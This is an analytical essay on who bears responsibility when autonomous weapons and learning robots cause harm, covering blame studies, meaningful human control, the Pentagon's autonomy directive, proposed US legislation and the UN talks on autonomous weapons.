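One reply is that whoever deploys the weapon accepts the risk. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This removes some of the unfairness of blaming that person, since they volunteered. But if a machine bombs prisoners, the general who accepted responsibility didn't decide to bomb them, and it would be odd to convict the general as if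 they had.

A better version of the reply holds the general responsible for taking the risk. Suppose tests show that a weapon makes one wrong attack in every 12 missions, and a general sends it on 120. Nobody can predict which missions will go wrong, but the general knows that about ten will. Sparrow's argument applies only to acts that nobody could foresee, and here only the details are unforeseeable.

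The same goes for the robot dog. Its maker may not have predicted the gallop, but could have predicted that a robot free to change its walk might get faster, and could have capped its speed. Engineers routinely build physical limits like this into workplace robots. A gap in responsibility remains only where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or where no sensible limit would have prevented it. I expect such cases to be uncommon for a robot arm and more common for a machine with a broad task.

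Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies already divide responsibility through the chain of command. Each person answers for their own part, the officer for choosing the weapon, for example, and the superior for setting the rules for its use. This fits most of the accidents that investigators have examined closely. Before the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, several people had made decisions that left the battery's crew badly informed. Having too many people to blame, as in such cases, is a different problem from having no one to blame.

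Another reply separates answering for harm from deserving blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who set an AI agent's limits in advance owe others an answer for what it does, even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The paper is about software agents, but the idea also suits a commander who sets limits for a drone. Organizations can owe compensation on a similar basis. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

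Whether this satisfies Sparrow depends on what the dead soldiers' relatives are owed. An army can give them an explanation and compensation without finding a culprit, but it can't give them someone who deserves punishment. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, uses an earlier scheme that distinguishes four gaps: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public institution that accounts for it to citizens, or nobody who was able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand. An army could close one of these gaps and leave the others open.

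### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame someone whether or not it is fair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest the machine to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water either, so they inferred from another tank that there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

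Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. The operators then made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the job of watching for rare failures, which people do badly. An Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot director is a similar case.

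The crumple zone and the responsibility gap can occur together, because when nobody can fairly be blamed, people are more tempted to blame whoever was closest to the controls.

### Whom people blame

Operators may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds after each alarm, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six. For the other three groups, software had grayed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

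In the first nine rounds, the software always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than each of the other groups, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Responses did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six options. People were also more accurate with one option, but no more accurate with two than with six. Limiting people to one option was therefore the only restriction that made the drone safer, and it also reduced their sense of responsibility.

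Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. (Ratings of the AI's responsibility did differ between the one-option and six-option groups, although the paper's summary reports no change.)

In the last round, people with several options had no more power to prevent the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. A company could exploit this by giving its operators a second, useless button. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". The participants were not trained operators, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The result also doesn't apply directly to approving military strikes, where refusing is usually a real option.

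Other people seem to shift blame toward the human too. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans. They weren't told which member caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a person 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI rather than another person, even when they imagined being that person. They apparently saw the AI as less free to choose.

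People can blame a machine when it clearly carried out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which one party asks the other to make money, and the other decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was a human or an AI. By analogy, a commander who gives a drone only a general goal might escape some of the blame for how the drone pursues it.

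When a court divides up the costs of harm, any blame that people place on a machine has to be reassigned. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. Initially, 36 percent of them assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

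A small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a visitor to a warehouse suffers an injury worth $100,000, and jurors move 5 percent of the fault from the robot to the visitor. In most US states the visitor would still collect $95,000. But a few states follow a rule called contributory negligence, under which a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

### Tracking and tracing

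Meaningful human control is partly an attempt to prevent the gap and the crumple zone before anyone gets hurt. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They describe software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did it by detecting snow in the background. Because it wasn't tracking the differences between the animals, it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

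The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and might cause, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine live, so Hepworth and colleagues' objection that meaningful human control depends on live supervision does not apply to this version of the concept. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behavior. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has the weapon under meaningful human control and is plainly guilty.

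Suppose a factory robot with learned movements is clearing a workbench. It picks up a box cutter that somebody left there and cuts a worker who reaches across. The robot slows down near people, but it would have moved the same way if it had been holding a sponge. Slowing down is meant to prevent injuries, and a blade changes what that requires, so the robot fails the tracking condition.

Tracing may fail as well. The engineer who installed the robot knows it can't recognize blades, but assumes that keeping them off the bench is the factory's job. The shift supervisor knows she answers for the bench, but thinks the robot can recognize blades. Neither understands both the robot's limitation and their own responsibility, as one person must. Telling the supervisor about the limitation would fix this, and a strict ban on blades at the bench would largely fix the tracking too. Santoni de Sio and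 van den Hoven explicitly allow designers to change a machine's surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

The tracking condition also applies to the earlier military example of the brigade's drone swarm and the scattering tanks. The commander's reasons for attacking include the absence of civilians nearby. If the drones respond only to the shape of a tank, they would also attack one parked beside an occupied house or one whose crew had surrendered. They would therefore fail the tracking condition, even on a day when every tank happens to stay in the open.

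Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail for such a weapon. The programmers know its limits but consider the commanders responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. An official rule that makes the commander responsible doesn't solve this, because it doesn't improve the commander's understanding of the weapon.

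A junior operator who has read the manual and expects to take the blame could satisfy the tracing condition without having the power to change anything, which would make that operator an ideal crumple zone. Longo cites later work that also requires an overseer to have real power over the outcome. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, which matters when a manager wants speed and a worker wants a wider safety margin.

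Researchers have begun to measure whether people feel they have this kind of control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with automated steering that headed for a motorcyclist without warning. Some drives used haptic shared control, while in others the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. The researchers regard the study as a trial of their method because the group was small and came from one university.

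### What the law offers the victims

Courts don't wait for philosophers to agree on who deserves blame. An injured worker and the victims of a wrongful strike have very different options:

| Legal route | What someone has to show | Who pays or faces punishment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation (typical US rules) | The injury came from the job | The employer or its insurer | Pain and suffering, and part of the lost wages |
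| Product liability | A defect caused the injury | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | Injuries from a sound machine that the employer altered or misused |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | The commander | Deaths for which no subordinate is guilty of a crime |
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke international law | The state | Deaths in lawful attacks, and violations that no court can hear |

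Workers' compensation avoids the responsibility gap by paying injured workers regardless of fault. In exchange, the worker usually can't sue the employer for more, so the best chance of full damages is often a claim against the company that made the machine. After a robot killed Robert Williams at Ford in 1979, his family sued Litton, whose subsidiary had built the system. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983, and Litton later settled without admitting negligence.

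A claim against the manufacturer may fail if the employer caused the danger. If a maintenance team swaps a rubber gripper for a steel one, for example, the manufacturer can argue that the machine was safe when sold. The worker may then receive only compensation that covers the hospital bill but not the pain, even though someone was clearly at fault.

Learned behavior makes responsibility harder to assign, because a robot may have been safe when it left the factory and become dangerous later. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Under those rules, the maker of Matthias's galloping dog would find it hard to argue that it was not responsible for the gallop.

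On the battlefield, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as a causal link to the harm. A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians is guilty, just as if they had used a rifle. Command responsibility is different, and applies when soldiers commit crimes and their commander fails to stop or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so if it bombs surrendering soldiers and no person intended it, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision to use the drone was criminal, and carelessness often isn't enough.

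State responsibility fits machines better, because a state answers for what its armed forces do and it makes little difference whether a pilot or a program chose the target. But the state is responsible only if the attack broke international law, and a strike that kills civilians through a reasonable mistake may not have. Victims also usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, because courts in one country rarely hear lawsuits over another country's military operations.

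Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the deaths of those aboard Iran Air Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

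## What law and military policy require of the person

Lawsuits and settlements come after people have died, but governments can also make rules in advance about what a person must do when a machine uses force. They disagree about how specific those rules should be. Some want to fix the person's role, for example by requiring someone to choose every human target. Others want the role to vary with the weapon and the situation.

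The laws of war place duties on people, whatever weapon they use. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules. A commander can verify a target before launching a weapon, but the duty to call off an attack is harder to apply when nobody is watching the weapon, because nothing can become apparent to anyone. Supporters of a fixed role can argue that someone must therefore watch, while supporters of flexibility can reply that the duty covers only what people learn.

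### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that the directive's requirement for human judgment neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor demands manual control, although news reports have often described it in those terms. People can exercise the judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive also sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapon systems, a process that would be unnecessary if every strike required a human in the loop.

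The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats told the UN that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A 2018 US government paper added that it can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

The approval procedure is much less flexible. Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research at the first stage and the head of acquisition at the second.

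At the first stage, these officials check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Before fielding, they check for realistic tests, trained operators and controls the operators can readily understand. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires another review.

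The exemptions depend on what the weapon attacks and whether anyone supervises it:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that can attack only the aircraft its pilot chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for local defense covers only objects |
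| Drone that finds enemy radars by itself and jams them | No | It uses nonlethal, nonphysical force against objects |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets and isn't defending anything nearby |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover some weapons, including mines, so a modern version of the CAPTOR might never be reviewed. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out decision-support systems like Maven, even though they can influence thousands of strikes. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, since a person who approves a strike may have little information besides the software's recommendation.

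It isn't clear whether US forces have any fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorize their deployment. The Congressional Research Service says the policy would allow deployment after the review, and that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the country is developing such weapons. Both accounts of the policy can be correct if officials could approve such a weapon but haven't.

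The strictest part of the directive applies the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI to these weapons, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior. A drone that nobody can contact after launch can meet this principle only by detecting its own unintended behavior and shutting itself down. If it misidentified a bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, nothing would trigger the shutdown.

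### The exception for nuclear weapons

The directive contains no separate rule for nuclear weapons, but in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them.

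A government that defends flexibility for other weapons has therefore accepted a fixed human role for nuclear weapons, probably because no gain in speed could justify even a small chance of a mistaken launch. So the dispute about other weapons is partly about how bad a mistake has to be to justify giving up flexibility for a fixed rule.

The written commitment may have become weaker. Guidance that accompanied a 2024 national security memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those nuclear decisions. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. This removed one of the places where the rule was written down, but it doesn't show that nuclear policy has changed.

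### A company's limit and the government's answer

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. At the end of the month Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than US policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that AI models weren't yet reliable enough for these weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day matter for national defense. His argument is a reason to wait, and it would weaken as models improved. The Pentagon had a separate argument about authority. Commanders and elected leaders answer for a war, so they arguably shouldn't need a supplier's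 permission to fight it lawfully. A company can reply that it is free to choose what it sells. But deciding who has the right to set the limit wouldn't settle how much human judgment a weapon needs.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, took the Pentagon's side on authority. Agencies must make sure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year. An official could easily read the policy as covering a contract that forbids one use of a model, even though such a contract is different from a hidden off switch.

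The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by September 3. The White House didn't specify how much human judgment the new version should require, but it called for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. Read literally, this definition excludes a drone that has lost its link, because people can no longer monitor or correct it. A looser reading could include the drone as long as it is working properly, because it would not need correction.

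In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how a fairly obscure Pentagon directive had become central to an argument in Washington. The deadline for updating the directive has passed with no public sign of an update. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed the directive without publishing it. By law, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the public might not find out.

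### What the Senate's draft would add

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would write both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon's review process into law. The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. But the senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

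The draft gives more content to "appropriate" by listing what the weapons and the Pentagon must provide:

| Duty | Problem it could reduce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system | Machines running with nobody in charge | How many machines one person may supervise |
| A way to intervene or end an attack | A mistake that someone notices in time | What happens when jamming cuts the link |
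| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Software failures | Whether the operator is still skilled enough to take over |
| Adequate monitoring data | Displays like those on the Vincennes, which didn't show whether a plane was climbing | Who decides what is adequate |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 | How to recover records from a drone that has exploded |
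| A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Units repeating one another's mistakes | Who outside the Pentagon may read it |

Most of these duties concern equipment and records. Like factory standards, they specify what the machine must provide but leave the person's role flexible. An operator could have a good display and a working abort button but only three seconds to use them.

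The duty to include a way to end an attack could be the strictest. If it means a person must be able to stop the weapon at any time, it would rule out much of what armies want to do when signals are jammed. But a manufacturer could argue that a timer that disarms the warhead after 15 minutes also meets the requirement. Congress would need to specify which meaning it intends.

The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it wouldn't ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the final decision personally while relying on software for the list of targets, and would face the same difficulty as an officer who approves a target without independent evidence.

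Enforcement looks weak. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Congress doesn't seem to have finished the bill. On December 3, lawmakers were still considering adding provisions on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). The duties in the table are therefore proposals, and the final text could drop or weaken any of them.

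The Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the secretary of defense can delegate the powers he already has. The Senate's draft proposes a similar command and would put it in charge of doctrine and joint training. If that happens, the command's training manuals may do more than the directive to determine what an appropriate level of judgment is in practice.

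### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Campaigners and many governments initially used the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States preferred "judgment", partly because "control" suggests that someone must operate the weapon by hand. By 2025 the draft text under discussion combined the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets each side decide how much judgement or control a situation requires.

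The draft's firmer parts would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict others through measures such as limits on their targets, duration and area of operation. Supporters of advance control want commanders to set much the same limits. A state could accept all of them without promising that a person will approve or watch any particular strike.

When the experts met in September 2026, three diplomats said that US and Russian opposition had put in doubt even a document that might lead to rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Before the next conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

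UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026. On November 21 the conference instead agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

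About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries calling for an outright preemptive ban. Many of the others would accept some autonomous weapons under strict rules.

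The United States is willing to discuss principles. It proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). In 2023 it issued a nonbinding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Its diplomats have argued that automatic target recognition can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, and that a broad ban could therefore lead to more deaths. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough, and campaigners blame Russia more than any other country for the slow progress.

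China has sounded more favorable to a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a drone that finds and attacks people on its own would fall outside the ban as long as someone could stop it. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so China would give up very little under such a ban.

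States that want a treaty could leave the consensus forum and negotiate among themselves, as supporters of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel land mines did. They would get clearer rules faster. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the land-mine treaty, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might also stay out of a treaty restricting them. Supporters can reply that a treaty creates a stigma that affects even countries that don't join, though it would be harder to stigmatize a software setting than a mine.

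### Should the rules fix the person's role?

Suppose one commander approves each strike near a town, while another lets a swarm find and attack targets there for six hours. Under a flexible standard, officials could call both levels of judgment appropriate, and critics would struggle to name a rule that either commander had broken. The standard is also likely to loosen under pressure, because an army that is losing will judge more risks appropriate and can cite the enemy's drones as part of the context. If the rule is instead that a person must choose every human target, a government has to break it or openly change it to allow anything else. Such a rule also gives engineers a definite requirement to design for and soldiers clear grounds to refuse an order.

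Defenders of flexibility argue, with good reason, that a rule requiring someone to press a button can't make them think. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in the mode that required a person to fire, and a person did. A captain who spends an hour studying the airspace before switching a ship to automatic may exercise far more judgment than that person did. A single rule would also have to suit both a crew facing eight missiles and a staff choosing which buildings to bomb over the next month. A rule that requires enough scrutiny of the staff's targets may leave the crew too little time to save the ship.

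Both arguments leave room for several fixed rules. Drivers have a general duty to drive carefully, but they also have to obey speed limits, which are lower beside a school than on a highway. Governments could likewise combine fixed rules for weapons with a general duty to use appropriate judgment, which would apply everywhere. Crews defending against missiles could supervise the weapon and veto its attacks. Wherever civilians live, a person would have to choose each target. In emptier places, a weapon's search for targets would have a maximum area and duration.

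Setting the person's role by category of use looks more workable than setting one role for every weapon or no fixed role. The Pentagon's directive already treats a gun that shoots at objects differently from one that shoots at people, and the treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would draw a similar line. The hard cases would be at the boundaries between categories. For example, if tanks drive from an empty plain into a village, the rules have to specify whether the drones chasing them must get a person's approval before continuing. People who think a machine should never kill would still object to any category that allows it.

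### What outsiders could check

Congress can check parts of the procedure. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, must report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must now also disclose waivers of the senior review. A report that a weapon passed its review wouldn't show how long an operator had to stop it. Auditors can investigate in more detail. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. Some of the projects involved target recognition.

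Inspectors could also examine the weapon to confirm that it has an abort command and measure how long it waits between selecting a target and firing. A drone with no radio receiver or cable can't have an operator who supervises it in flight, so a ban on such drones would be fairly easy to check, even from wreckage. With a drone like the Altius, though, inspectors couldn't tell which rule its crew had been using. Arms inspectors can count missiles or test for chemicals, but a weapon's software may change after they inspect it.

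Records of approvals would help more. If a log shows 40 approvals by one person in ten minutes, that person had an average of 15 seconds for each. Inspectors could pick strikes at random and ask for the approval and the evidence behind it. A sample could miss a few unapproved strikes, but it would quickly reveal a widespread failure to get approval.

Armed forces won't hand such logs to their rivals, since the logs would reveal how their weapons choose targets. A partial solution is to publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from its contents. The code reveals nothing about the targets, but if anyone alters the log later, the log will no longer match the code. An investigator who gets access years afterward could tell whether the armed force had rewritten its records. The fingerprint can't prove that the original entries were true or complete, so the investigator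 would still have to compare them with known strikes to find any strikes missing from the log.
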